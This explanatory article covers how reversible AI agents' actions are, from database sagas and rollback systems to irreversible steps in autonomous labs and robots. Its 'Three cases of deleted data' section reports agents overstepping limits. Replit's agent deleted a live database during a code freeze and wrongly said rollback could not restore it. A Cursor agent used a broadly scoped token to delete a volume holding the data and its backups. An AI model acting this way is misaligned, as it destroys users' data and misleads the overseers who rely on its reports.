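# Irreversible actions by physical AI agents: recovery and safety monitoring in autonomous laboratories and robots

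## What does it mean for an agent's action to be reversible?

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model with access to tools, which are functions the model can call to read a file, search the web, send a message or start a machine.

A digital agent acts only through software. For example, when a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, it reads the source files, edits them and runs the tests. A physical agent, or embodied agent, sends commands that move robots or operate instruments. For example, a robot arm told to "put the cup in the sink" works out the movements from camera images. In an autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving laboratory, software chooses experiments and machines carry them out in a loop. Suppose such a laboratory is used to find a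 dye that survives sunlight. The software picks a recipe, pumps and a robot arm prepare it, and an instrument measures how much colour is left after an hour under a lamp. The software then uses the reading to pick the next recipe. This loop may run at night with nobody in the room.

All of these agents plan a step, act, observe the result and plan again. Sooner or later a step is wrong, and what happens next depends on whether anyone can undo it. A programmer whose agent has spoiled a file can often restore an earlier recorded state, which is called a rollback, but a laboratory whose robot has poured the wrong acid into its only sample has no earlier version to restore. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo or make good its effect at an acceptable cost, so whether an action counts as irreversible depends largely on what cost is acceptable.

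### The agent's record and the world

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, ask what happens when a user changes their mind while a digital agent is halfway through a job. They describe the agent's situation at time $t$ as a pair $(E_t, W_t)$. $E_t$ is the agent's record, which consists of its context, beliefs and the information it has gathered. $W_t$ is the state of the world, meaning the changes the agent's actions have made outside it. Software can always restore the record to an earlier point because it is data, but the changes to the world may not be reversible.

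Suppose a robot adds 5 ml of acid to a beaker at step 12 and then hits a software fault. An operator restores the agent's record from step 11, which doesn't include the acid now in the beaker. If the agent continues without checking the beaker, it will add another 5 ml, so restoring the record is useful here only if the agent also makes that check.

Zhai and colleagues leave elapsed time out of the model because it can't be recovered, so it doesn't affect their choice of where to roll back to. This is reasonable for an agent that books travel, but less reasonable for one in a laboratory, where a reaction continues while the agent replans.

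### Four classes of action

Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what they do to the world. Write $\mathrm{exec}(a)$ for the effect of carrying out action $a$.

- Some actions leave the world unchanged, such as reading a file or querying a database. They need no undoing.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse $a^{-1}$, so that $\mathrm{exec}(a^{-1}) \circ \mathrm{exec}(a) = \mathrm{id}$: doing $a$ and then $a^{-1}$ amounts to doing nothing. Creating a file and deleting it again is the standard example.
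- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but some further action, the compensating action, leaves the world in an acceptable state. A correction can follow a mistaken email, and a traveller can cancel a ticket for a fee.
- For an irreversible action no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. Examples are a settled payment and the deletion of unique data without a backup.

They call the first class "idempotent", which is a little misleading. In mathematics, an operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a hotplate to 80 °C meets that definition, but it still heats whatever is on the plate, so "leaves the world unchanged" is the safer definition.

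Zhai and colleagues derive their main claim from the four classes, that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". If the user's new wishes conflict with a compensable action the agent has already taken, satisfying them takes resources to compensate for that action. If they conflict with an irreversible one, no agent can satisfy them in full, however capable its model. The argument covers only actions already taken, so a better planner can still help beforehand by putting the irreversible step last.

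### Databases and planning

The classes are much older than language-model agents. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defined them for database transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or have no effect. An action is "protected" if the system can and must undo it when a transaction fails, "unprotected" if it need not be undone, and "real" if it cannot be undone. Gray's examples of real actions already included operations on physical devices such as cash dispensers and airplane wings. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he added drilling a hole in a piece of metal.

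Gray also described the compensating transaction. For example, a company that has underpaid someone leaves the old payment in the books and makes a second one. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, turned this into a method for jobs that run for hours or days. The programmer splits the job into steps $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and supplies a compensating step $C_i$ for each one that the system might have to take back. The system then guarantees that either the whole job runs or the sequence $T_1, \dots, T_j, C_j, \dots, C_1$ does, with the compensations in reverse order. Zhai and colleagues say they modeled their taxonomy on this scheme.

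Compensating for an action can undo its effect without restoring the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, cancelling a seat subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the old number would be a mistake, because other passengers may have booked in the meantime. They also acknowledge that a transaction that fires a missile may have no compensation.

Classical planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading to a goal, has a stricter notion. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021), in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming*, work with STRIPS, a simple formal language in which a state is a set of facts and an action adds some facts and deletes others. Let $S$ be a set of states. An action $a$ is "uniformly $S$-reversible" if there is one fixed sequence of actions $\pi$ such that,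 for every state $s$ in $S$ in which $a$ is possible, doing $a$ and then $\pi$ leads back to exactly $s$:

$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

Whether an action is reversible depends on the set of states $S$. For example, if a hotplate is on, switching it on again reverses the action "switch the hotplate off". If the hotplate is already off, the action does nothing, and switching the hotplate on afterwards would not restore the earlier state. No single sequence of actions restores the earlier state in both cases, so the action is reversible over the states in which the hotplate is on, but not over all states.

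Whether an action is reversible in this sense also depends on which facts someone chose to include in the planner's model. If the model records only whether a hotplate is on or off, the planner will treat turning it on and turning it off as exact inverses, even if the sample burned in between.

The planning definition doesn't allow for partial remedies, so the database tradition is more useful for those. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Before a digital agent acts, the software looks for a sequence of undo steps and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. An exact inverse can score up to 1, a compensation loses points for what it leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee, and an irreversible effect scores 0. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one impossible step reduces it to 0. Kang and colleagues note that the score measures recoverability,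 not the overall safety of the action.

### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues also propose a number for a whole task. If $A_T$ is the set of tools available for task $T$, the reversibility ratio is

$$\rho(T) = \frac{\text{number of tools in } A_T \text{ that are reversible or leave the world unchanged}}{\text{number of tools in } A_T}$$

Suppose a bench robot has eight tools. Three of them change nothing: reading a balance, photographing the bench and looking up a protocol. Two are reversible: moving the empty arm and opening or closing a cabinet. Taking a fresh pipette tip is compensable, since someone can restock the box. Heating the sample and mixing two liquids are irreversible if there is no spare material. Five of the eight tools either change nothing or are reversible, so $\rho = 5/8 = 0.625$.

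The ratio only counts tools, so it doesn't measure how often the agent uses each one or how much damage one use can do. Adding eight more read-only sensors would raise it to 13/16, or about 0.81, but heating the sample would be just as irreversible as before. Replacing a harmless liquid with a concentrated acid would not change the ratio.

Zhai and colleagues expect at least $(1-\rho)n$ actions in a run of $n$ to carry an unavoidable penalty if the user's wishes change. For the bench robot and 100 actions, that would be 37.5. But a run might consist of 90 readings and arm movements and 10 heating steps, in which case only 10 actions would carry the penalty. The bound holds if the agent calls all its tools equally often, but few real tasks use tools that evenly.

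Their experiment only partly supports the ratio. They had a language model carry out simulated office tasks, such as planning an event, and changed the instructions midway. The agent went back to the earliest action that conflicted with the new instructions and replanned from there. A separate copy of the same model graded the results from 1 to 5. With a ratio of 1, the agent scored 0.19 points below one that knew the final instructions from the start. At ratios of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, the gap was 0.77, 0.68 and 0.44 points. Having some tools with lasting effects clearly lowered the agent's score, but the gap did not widen further as the number of such tools increased.

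An agent can have many irreversible tools and seldom use them. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) labelled 536 tools that digital agents can call through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Their draft labels put 333 under "no effect", 31 under "restorable" and 115, or 21.5%, under "irreversible", with the rest in between. The first two categories give a reversibility ratio of about 0.68. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify a sample of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The two studies covered different tools and used different judges, so the exact gap between their figures means little.

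An individual call can be dangerous even if calls of its kind are a small share of the total. One group of calls in Anthropic's sample involved moving laboratory containers of metallic sodium, which reacts violently with water. Anthropic could not tell whether such actions were real or simulated.

### Why the class of an action can change

The table applies the four classes to five digital and five physical actions. The digital rows mostly follow examples from Zhai and colleagues. Their paper does not classify bench work, so the physical rows extend its definitions.

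| Action | Usual class | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file | World unchanged | Opening the file sets off another program |
| Create a file | Reversible | Someone acts on the file before the agent deletes it |
| Send an email | Compensable, by a correction | The email contained a secret |
| Book a ticket | Compensable, for a fee | The train has left |
| Delete a dataset | Irreversible without a backup | The agent can restore a complete copy |
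| Photograph a sample | World unchanged | The sample is sensitive to light |
| Move an empty arm | Reversible | The arm hits something |
| Heat a sample | Irreversible if heat alters the material | The sample is plain water, which cools again |
| Mix two liquids | Irreversible for those portions | The laboratory has more of both |
| Drop a glass vial | Compensable if the contents are replaceable | The vial held the only sample |

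Almost every entry in the middle column has a condition. Waghmare and Sufi set out three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the agent must already be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen the changed state or acted on it. A backup of a dataset can meet all three. If a robot mixes the contents of two flasks, a laboratory notebook that lists those contents exactly meets only the first, because no command can return the original liquids to their flasks.

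Spare material is the closest thing a laboratory has to a backup. If a vial of stock solution breaks, a second vial of the same solution lets the work continue but does not restore the first, so the accident is compensable rather than reversible. Repeated accidents may use up the spares.

A reversible action can become irreversible over time. If a robot puts a plate of living cells into the freezer by mistake, someone who notices after ten seconds can take it out again, but by the next morning the cells are dead. Software actions can also become harder to undo as other people keep working. When Waghmare and Sufi tested files that a colleague had edited after the agent did, restoring a saved copy erased the colleague's edits in all eight test cases.

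Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on how much loss people will accept. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop. The shop's policy determines whether the customer gets a full refund or store credit, and whether the shop cancels the replacement it has ordered from its supplier. A laboratory might similarly have to judge whether spending a week remaking a compound would be a nuisance or would end the project.

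Experts disagree about how to classify common actions. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable. Waghmare and Sufi class any deliberate message to an outsider as irreversible, since deleting it does not make the reader forget, and Anthropic uses an email to a customer as its example of an irreversible action. Sufi reviewed 150 of the draft labels with an AI system's help and rated 148 tools. He agreed with the label for 75, chose a more severe class for 67 and chose a milder one for six. Sufi is a co-author and approved suggestions in batches, so his review is not an independent check, but the imbalance suggests that it is easy to label actions "restorable" too often.

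These schemes do not fit physical actions well. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical screens, counts physical effects as irreversible when nobody can undo them. Waghmare and Sufi put all changes of physical state in a class they call "hard to recover" and suggest asking a person every time. That looks excessive for a robot moving its empty arm. However, their classes describe actions that succeed as requested and leave out malfunctions, which are often the main concern with a robot arm. For example, an arm that sweeps through a rack of glassware can retrace its path exactly, but this does not repair the broken glass.

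## How do digital agents undo their mistakes, and when can they not?

A digital agent can undo a mistake by returning to a checkpoint (a saved state of its work) or by taking a compensating action. Checkpoints work best for the agent's own files. Compensating actions are mainly for effects on other people's systems, such as bookings.

### Returning to a checkpoint

A complete checkpoint covers the agent's files, its running programs and its context, which is the text the language model works from. Restoring the files alone may not undo a mistake. For example, if an agent changes a web server's settings file, the server may hold the new settings in memory and keep using them after someone restores the file. Tools such as CRIU and DMTCP save the state of running programs, and DeltaBox does this for the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) in which agents often work.

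Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a simpler system that saves files and context but not running programs. Each time the model is about to make a decision, the system records a checkpoint $d_t = (c_t, s_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context and $s_t$ is the content of the agent's working folder. A rewind then goes as follows:

1. The agent concludes that it is stuck and asks to rewind. In the tests, it could base this on feedback from an automatic checker that kept rejecting its work.
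2. The system lists the checkpoints with a summary of what the agent did after each one, and the agent chooses one.
3. The agent writes a note about what it has learned, such as which explanation turned out to be wrong.
4. The system stops the current attempt and restores the folder. It reverses later edits, brings back deleted files and removes new ones. It also cuts the context back to the same point.
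5. The system adds the note to the restored context, and the agent continues from there.

When it rewinds, the system reads the results of earlier steps from its log instead of running them again, so an email the agent sent before the checkpoint is not sent twice. An email sent after the checkpoint stays sent, but the agent's context no longer mentions it. The agent can then learn only from the note that it should not send another.

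Zhuang and colleagues tested the system on MettleBench, a set of 82 software engineering assignments they adapted from five existing benchmarks. Each assignment has between 5 and 12 requirements, which the agent can't see. When the agent submits its work, a program describes the first requirement the work fails, and the run ends if five submissions in a row fail the same one. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments without rewinding and 87.8% when it could rewind. The researchers also resumed 50 failed runs from identical copies, with and without the rewind function. The agent rescued 30% of them with it and 8% without it.

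In one assignment, the agent had to repair a library for astronomical images and build a catalogue that included six deliberately damaged test files. These files had to stay unchanged, but a wrong setting made the catalogue program overwrite them with valid images. An agent that could only continue from its current state made new damaged files, which didn't match the originals. Another agent restarted from the beginning after each failure, which restored the original files but discarded the finished repairs. It still hadn't succeeded after 26 restarts. The agent with the rewind function returned to just before the catalogue step, which kept the repairs. It then changed the setting and met all ten requirements.

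The researchers also removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered:

| What a rewind restores or keeps | Assignments completed |
|---|---|
| No rewind available | 62.2% |
| Files, context and note | 87.8% |
| Files and note, but not context | 65.9% |
| Files and context, but no note | 51.2% |
| Context and note, but not files | 43.9% |

Restoring an agent's context without restoring its files was worse than having no rewind at all. The agent forgets changes that are still in the files, like a robot that forgets it has already added the acid.

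MettleBench probably makes rewinding look more useful than it usually is, because its tasks involve many operations that ordinary tools can't undo, such as deleting a column from a database. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, rewinding raised the success rate only from 78.7% to 83.1%.

### When to go back, and how far

AgentRewind relies on the agent to ask for a rewind, and an agent may not notice that it has gone wrong. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, add a reviewer, which is a separate call to the same language model. It looks at the run whenever the agent asks for a rollback, and also at intervals. If it lets the run continue, it gives an urgency score $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the next scheduled review comes after

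$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps. The default limits are 4 and 8, so a score of 0.5 means another review after six steps.

If the reviewer decides to roll back, the model identifies the part of the run that probably contains the error, then looks there for the latest checkpoint without the obstacle. Returning to that checkpoint lets the agent avoid the obstacle without losing more good work than necessary.

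The method, called rollback-induced reflection, also separates lessons from descriptions of the current state. Suppose an agent finds a key in a desk, takes it and later rolls back to before it opened the desk. Knowing that the key was in the desk is still useful, but the agent no longer has the key. The memory kept after the rollback therefore holds the goal, facts about the environment, a history of earlier attempts and the reason for the latest failure, but not what the agent currently has or where it is.

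Yu and colleagues tested this with three language models on three benchmarks. Depending on the model, average success was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than with the best alternative. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, DeepSeek-V3 succeeded in 67.9% of tasks with no recovery method. Its success rate was 70.5% when it only kept the lessons, 69.4% when it only rolled back, and 76.8% when it did both.

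Rollback can also reduce an agent's success, as when an earlier method, GA-Rollback, lowered the same model's success rate on ScienceWorld to 53.5%. GA-Rollback rolled back about three times per task, compared with 0.9 times for the new method, which suggests that unnecessary rollbacks contributed to the drop. Even the successful rollbacks are weak evidence about real laboratories, since a ScienceWorld agent can undo heating a substance only because the substance is simulated.

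### Compensating for a step

Restoring a checkpoint of the agent's folder doesn't undo a hotel reservation, which is stored in the hotel's database. Garcia-Molina and Salem designed the saga pattern for databases, but it also suits this case well because it gives every step a compensating step.

Suppose an agent reserves a flight ($T_1$) and a hotel room ($T_2$), and then fails to find a rental car ($T_3$). The system cancels the room ($C_2$) and then the flight ($C_1$). It doesn't need $C_3$, because it never rented a car. Each reservation takes effect as soon as the agent makes it, so the traveller may have to pay cancellation fees, and the hotel may have already turned away another guest. Leaving the trip half booked would also be risky. *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas*, an introduction to the pattern for programmers, notes that the user might try again and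 book every part twice.

Chang and Geng's *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the pattern to groups of language-model agents that plan together. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the system generates the compensating actions when it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order if something fails. A language model therefore has to specify in advance how to undo each step, and an error in a compensating action may go unnoticed until the system has to run it.

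According to Kang and colleagues, STRATUS, a system of agents that repair faults in cloud services, divides each repair into limited transactions and saves a checkpoint for each. An "undo agent" keeps a list of the actions taken, with the latest on top. The system keeps or reverses the changes based on a measure of the fault's severity, a rule called transactional non-regression. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud software, recommends this kind of safeguard but finds that the evidence for it and related practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

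Kang and colleagues also tested a simplified version of SagaLLM's method on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Compared with having no safeguard, it raised the average task score in only 7 of 18 combinations of model and business, and it lowered the scores of the two strongest models in all three businesses. This is weak evidence against the original system, because the method was simplified and the scores measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm. The results do suggest that adding compensation to a capable agent can make it worse at completing tasks.

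The StreamBench experiment by Zhai and colleagues gives a more favourable result. The user's instructions change halfway through an office task of 12 to 15 steps, and each change contradicts a compensable action that the agent has already taken. The researchers ran 1,008 trials with DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each way of responding to the change. Their method first compensates for the actions that need undoing, then replans from the earliest conflict.

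| Response to the new instructions | Quality (1 to 5) | Completed steps wasted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 1.99 | 0 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 2.78 | 0 |
| Go back to the earliest conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as going back to the earliest conflict, and the difference in quality was small enough to be due to chance. But including the conflict checks and grading, going back used about 137,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run, compared with 117,000 for a restart. When the user narrowed the requirements, going back scored 2.72, compared with 1.92 for continuing without undoing anything. When the user only added a requirement, the scores were nearly the same, at 3.60 for going back and 3.63 for continuing.

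StreamBench's tools are all simulated, so a cancellation always has the effect the researchers gave it, whereas a real airline might refuse a refund.

### Effects that rollback does not reach

AgentRewind restores only one folder, so it can't recall messages, reverse payments or bring back data the agent deleted from an online service. Commercial products have similar limits. Claude Code saves checkpoints of the code and conversation. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which compared agent products with operating systems, notes that these checkpoints don't cover changes made through the command line or most edits by sub-agents, the helper agents to which the main agent delegates work. Rewinding may therefore restore a file the agent edited but not one it deleted with a command.

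There is little research on how digital agents undo their mistakes. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep memory or other state between sessions. Only 27 (6%) included a rollback mechanism, and none of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after the stored state had become corrupted. The review does not cover all relevant work, but several rounds of the search specifically targeted rollback and related subjects, so the low figure is unlikely to result from neglecting them. The 27 include systems that only correct the agent's own memory, and Ding and colleagues consider rollback of effects on the outside world even rarer.

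*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) examined what happens when people use existing recovery mechanisms, covering 38 agent programs in practical use and 12 research systems, with evidence up to November 2026. Of 128 public reports of someone using a recovery mechanism in real work, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one and 45 a failure, and 10 were unclear. Rollback fully recovered the run in one of 15 reports. One user of the coding tool Aider lost their own unsaved changes when they undid a bad edit, and Kilo Code's "revert" function undid the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents.

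These figures don't show how often rollback fails, because most of the reports came from GitHub pages where users report problems and rarely mention an undo that worked. But the failures show how a mechanism can work as designed and still leave the user worse off. Hapuarachchi also found no program in practical use that compensates for an agent's effects on outside systems, such as bookings and payments, although three of the research systems had tested this.

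### Three cases of deleted data

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him a rollback could not restore the data, but when he tried one, it worked.

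Tom's Hardware reported in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (2026) that an agent with access to the production server deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*, a Swedish television production. The backup system had failed, so the editors lost months of work and had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage, which had survived. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI.

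An agent's deletion is harder to undo when the backups are stored with the data. In April 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met a problem with login credentials in the test environment of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. It found an access token with broad permissions and used it to delete a storage volume at the cloud provider Railway. The volume held the live database and, as SC Media reported, the backups, so both were deleted. The deletion took one command and, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, caused a 30-hour outage.

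Accounts of the recovery differ. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the company restored the database from a three-month-old backup. On Railway's own blog, Abdelwahab says that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. SC Media also reports that Railway's team restored the data, and says it did so within an hour. The company may have used the old backup until Railway recovered the rest, but the reports don't confirm this.

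Abdelwahab explains that the agent's command was so destructive because it went through Railway's programming interface, where deleting a volume took effect at once and the customer could not undo it. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion. Railway has since added the same delay to the programming interface, so an identical command from the same agent would now be reversible for two days. A digital agent's mistakes can be undone only where someone has built rollback into the environment in which it works.

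## Why can a physical action often not be undone?

Railway could make a deletion reversible because it controlled the storage system and could keep the old data for another two days, but a laboratory can't keep the original contents of a flask after a robot has poured acid into it. The reasons a physical action can't be undone vary with the action, and some are much easier to work around than others.

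### Mixing, using up and breaking

Two liquids that dissolve in each other mix by themselves, but separating them takes energy. The theoretical minimum is small. For one mole of an ideal half-and-half mixture at room temperature, it is about 1.7 kilojoules, roughly enough to bring a teaspoon of water to the boil. In practice, separation also requires a still or a similar device, hours of work and a way to check the product, and some material stays behind in the equipment. If a kitchen robot stirs salt into a batter instead of sugar, the mistake is also impractical to undo, because a kitchen has no equipment for removing the salt.

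After a chemical reaction, the original substances no longer exist. In *LabApprentice*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 run a robot arm at a real chemistry bench. In the longest task, the arm mixed a conductive polymer with a liquid containing acrylic acid and heated the mixture at 60 °C for two hours, until it set into a gel. Cooling the gel doesn't turn it back into a liquid, because the small molecules have joined into a network. Similarly, a robot that glues the wrong two parts together may be unable to undo the mistake once the glue sets.

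Other actions use up material. A robot that saws a plank too short can't lengthen it, and restoring a laboratory robot's software doesn't bring back a sample it has spilled. How much the loss matters depends on the material. Xu and colleagues mostly poured water, which is easy to replace. They repeated each of their four simpler tasks with an agent that had no stored experience, but skipped this comparison for the gel because of the material's cost.

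Robots often break things through small errors of position. If the robot and the object it touches have a combined stiffness $k$, an error of $e$ produces a force of about

$$F = k\,e$$

*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives an example in which the stiffness is 100,000 newtons per metre, so a 1 mm error produces a force of about 100 newtons. That is roughly the weight of a 10 kg object and more than enough to break thin glassware. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, the agent cracked a plastic measuring dish, and the operator stopped the run. *SafeLab*, a simulated benchmark for laboratory robots, starts from the same concern that a small error in position, force or tilt can spill a liquid or permanently damage equipment.

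Machines wear even when every action succeeds. One manufacturer rates the touch-sensitive skin of its robot hand for more than 100,000 presses at 40 newtons. At one such press every ten seconds, a hand working around the clock would reach that number in under 12 days, although most grasps are gentler. Laboratory pump seals and electrodes age too. Someone can replace these parts, so wear is usually compensable, but the robot can't reverse it by moving differently.

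### Contamination and injury

Contamination lets one mistake spoil later actions that are themselves correct. If a pipette tip that has touched sample A dips into a shared stock bottle, every sample later made from the bottle will contain a little of A. Rinsing only dilutes the residue. If each rinse leaves 1% of it behind, three rinses leave one millionth, which is probably harmless for a dye but may not be for DNA, because common tests copy a few molecules until there are enough to detect. A kitchen robot can also carry bacteria from raw chicken to a salad, and cleaning its gripper afterwards does not remove them from the salad.

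Contamination also makes it harder to tell whether a recovery has worked. According to *AI for Science in Space* (2026), a review of autonomous laboratories and fieldwork, evidence of a useful recovery must include the sample's identity and contamination status. A robot that puts a fallen vial back in the rack may therefore not have saved the experiment.

Injury is the clearest case of an irreversible effect. A splash of concentrated alkali can blind a technician, and a robot arm can crush a hand against a bench. Treatment and money may help the injured person, but they cannot restore a lost eye.

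### Reversing or stopping a command

A robot arm can return to its earlier position by retracing its movement, but this does not necessarily restore the objects it has touched. Suppose a cap slips while a robot is unscrewing it from a vial. *Physical AI* points out that the vial may still be standing, but the cap has moved and its threads may be half disengaged, and that returning the arm to its earlier pose does not undo these changes.

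A material's behavior can similarly depend on its past. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on gels, polymers and other soft materials. The same recipe can give different results depending on the order of the steps, their timing and the conditions in the room. Some of these materials also show hysteresis, meaning their response depends on what happened to them before. A gel that a robot has heated to 60 °C and cooled back to 20 °C may differ from one that stayed at 20 °C.

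In *CRONOS*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured how this problem builds up for a simulated robot. They trained SpatialVLA, a vision-language-action model (a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements), to put objects on plates and similar targets. When the simulator tidied the scene before every task, the trained model succeeded in 65% of tests. When it tidied only after every 32 tasks, the model succeeded in 2%. Returning the arm to its starting pose before each task, which a real robot can do without help, raised success to 14%. The objects still drifted apart, and some ended up where the arm could not reach them. Success rose to 64% only when the simulator also reset the scene each time an object had fallen off the table or left the arm's reach. A simulator can do this automatically, but in a real workshop a person usually has to do it.

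Stopping a command may not stop its effect either. In one of Xu and colleagues' tasks, the arm had to pour 3 or 4 grams of water into each of two dishes, to within half a gram. In the third run, the agent measured about 0.8 grams arriving after it had told the arm to stop, which was enough by itself to miss the target. The arm couldn't remove water from a dish, so the operator emptied overfilled dishes by hand. The agent then stored a rule to stop 0.8 grams early, which it later revised to 1.2 grams. With this rule, it filled both dishes correctly in the fourth and fifth runs, after failing to do so in the first three. A chemical reaction may also keep giving off heat after a stop command, and a cup that has slipped out of a gripper keeps falling whatever the arm does next.

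### Why matter has no checkpoint

A computer can restore a file from a checkpoint because it stores the file as bits, each with one of two values. It can read every bit without changing it and write the same pattern back later. No instrument can read and rewrite the state of a flask of liquid in this way. One millilitre of water contains about $3 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, and a thermometer gives only a single temperature for all of them.

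Often no sensor measures the properties that matter, such as a hairline crack or a trace of moisture in a reagent. Robots have similar gaps in their sensing. *Physical AI* compares three commercial robot hands, none of which has sensors in the palm or the inner parts of the fingers, so the control software receives no direct measurement of a load that rests there.

The record may also describe what the software ordered instead of what happened. Many laboratory devices use stepper motors, which turn in small fixed steps, and the controller tracks their position by counting the steps it has commanded. An overloaded motor can miss steps, which makes the count wrong. *AEGIS* (2026), a monitoring system for liquid-handling robots, addresses physical failures that never appear in the robot's log. In an autonomous laboratory, a bad result from such a failure also affects the choice of the next experiment.

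Better sensors would improve the record of an earlier state, but no device can use that record to turn a reacted mixture back into the unreacted one. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) states that "Physical systems are not Git repositories", referring to the tool programmers use to save and restore versions of their code. After a robot has collided with something, people can only repair the damage or make up for it. Researchers who want to know what would have happened otherwise can rebuild the situation in a simulation and try a different action, but the result is evidence only about the simulation.

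Laboratories do use the word "checkpoint", but only for a record of the work. *Physical AI* recommends that after each transfer the system record the sample's identity, the measured quantity and whether the step is complete. This helps a restarted robot find its place and avoid giving the same dose twice. But the record can be out of date if someone has since moved the container. *La Agente Óptima* (2026), software for running autonomous laboratories, therefore compares its saved state with reality when it starts up. If an experiment was running when the software crashed, it puts the robot into an error state instead of resuming from a saved state that may no longer be accurate.

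### Measurements that use up the sample

Some measurements destroy what they measure. In *PACE-SIMS*, Ievlev, Hare and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 run a mass spectrometer that fires ions at a thin film and analyses the material they knock out. Each measurement removes the material it analyses, so the agent can't measure the same spot again if the settings were wrong.

The beam wears away the film it measures, so the researchers set aside spare spots before the run. The agent made 35 measurements in 8.1 hours, rejected five and repeated them on spare spots. Three of the five failed because the films wore away at different speeds. The plan required 50 to 60 data points across the film, and the first attempts on three of the four samples gave 48, 66 and 45. An ordinary automated queue would have kept the first sample's settings for all four and used up film on unsuitable data.

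Electron microscopes damage specimens more gradually. Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026), in *STEMGym*, built a simulated microscope in which an agent has a fixed budget of 5,000 electrons per square ångström, a unit of area about the size of an atom. An image costs

$$c = 100\,d\,z^2$$

where $d$ is the relative brightness of the beam and $z$ the magnification factor. With both set to 1 the agent can take 50 images, which cover about 3% of a specimen with 1,600 fields. At double magnification it can take only 12. In reality a single exposure may be too much. The researchers behind *MicroCup* (2026), a method for preparing frozen liquids for analysis, found that one pass of an ion beam had badly deformed a droplet. The specimen they made from it broke as soon as the actual measurement began.

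A robot that squeezes a peach to check whether it is ripe may bruise it, and each squeeze also wears the robot's fingertip a little.

These cases are a problem for safeguards that classify commands as reading or writing. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts a tool in the lowest class if it has no entry of its own but carries a trusted "read-only" label. By default, tools in that class need no extra approval. A developer could easily give that label to an instrument's "measure" command, because it returns only data. Whether the command is harmless depends on the instrument and how much of the sample is left.

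### Fifty steps with a 1% chance of failure

Small failure rates matter more when failures are permanent. Suppose a protocol has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of failing, and any failure ruins the sample. The chance of getting through all 50 is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

Now suppose the laboratory can repair some failures. *Physical AI* writes $p$ for the chance that a step works at the first attempt, $d$ for the chance of detecting a failure and $r$ for the chance that the repair of a detected failure succeeds. If all 50 steps are alike, the chance of finishing is

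$$P = \left[\,p + (1-p)\,d\,r\,\right]^{50}$$

If the laboratory detects 62.5% of failures and 80% of the repairs work, it repairs half of all failures ($0.625 \times 0.8 = 0.5$). Each step then has a 99.5% chance of ending well, and the whole protocol has about a 78% chance.

A laboratory can also run several copies of the experiment. With three independent copies and no repairs, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-0.605)^3$, or about 94%. The last row of the table shows a digital agent that detects every failure, rolls the step back and retries it once.

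| After a failed step | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The sample is lost | $0.99^{50}$ | 61% |
| The laboratory repairs half of the failures | $0.995^{50}$ | 78% |
| The sample is lost, but there are three copies | $1-(1-0.605)^3$ | 94% for at least one |
| The agent rolls back and retries once | $0.9999^{50}$ | 99.5% |

The laboratory would need six copies to match the digital agent, with six times the material and perhaps six times the machine time.

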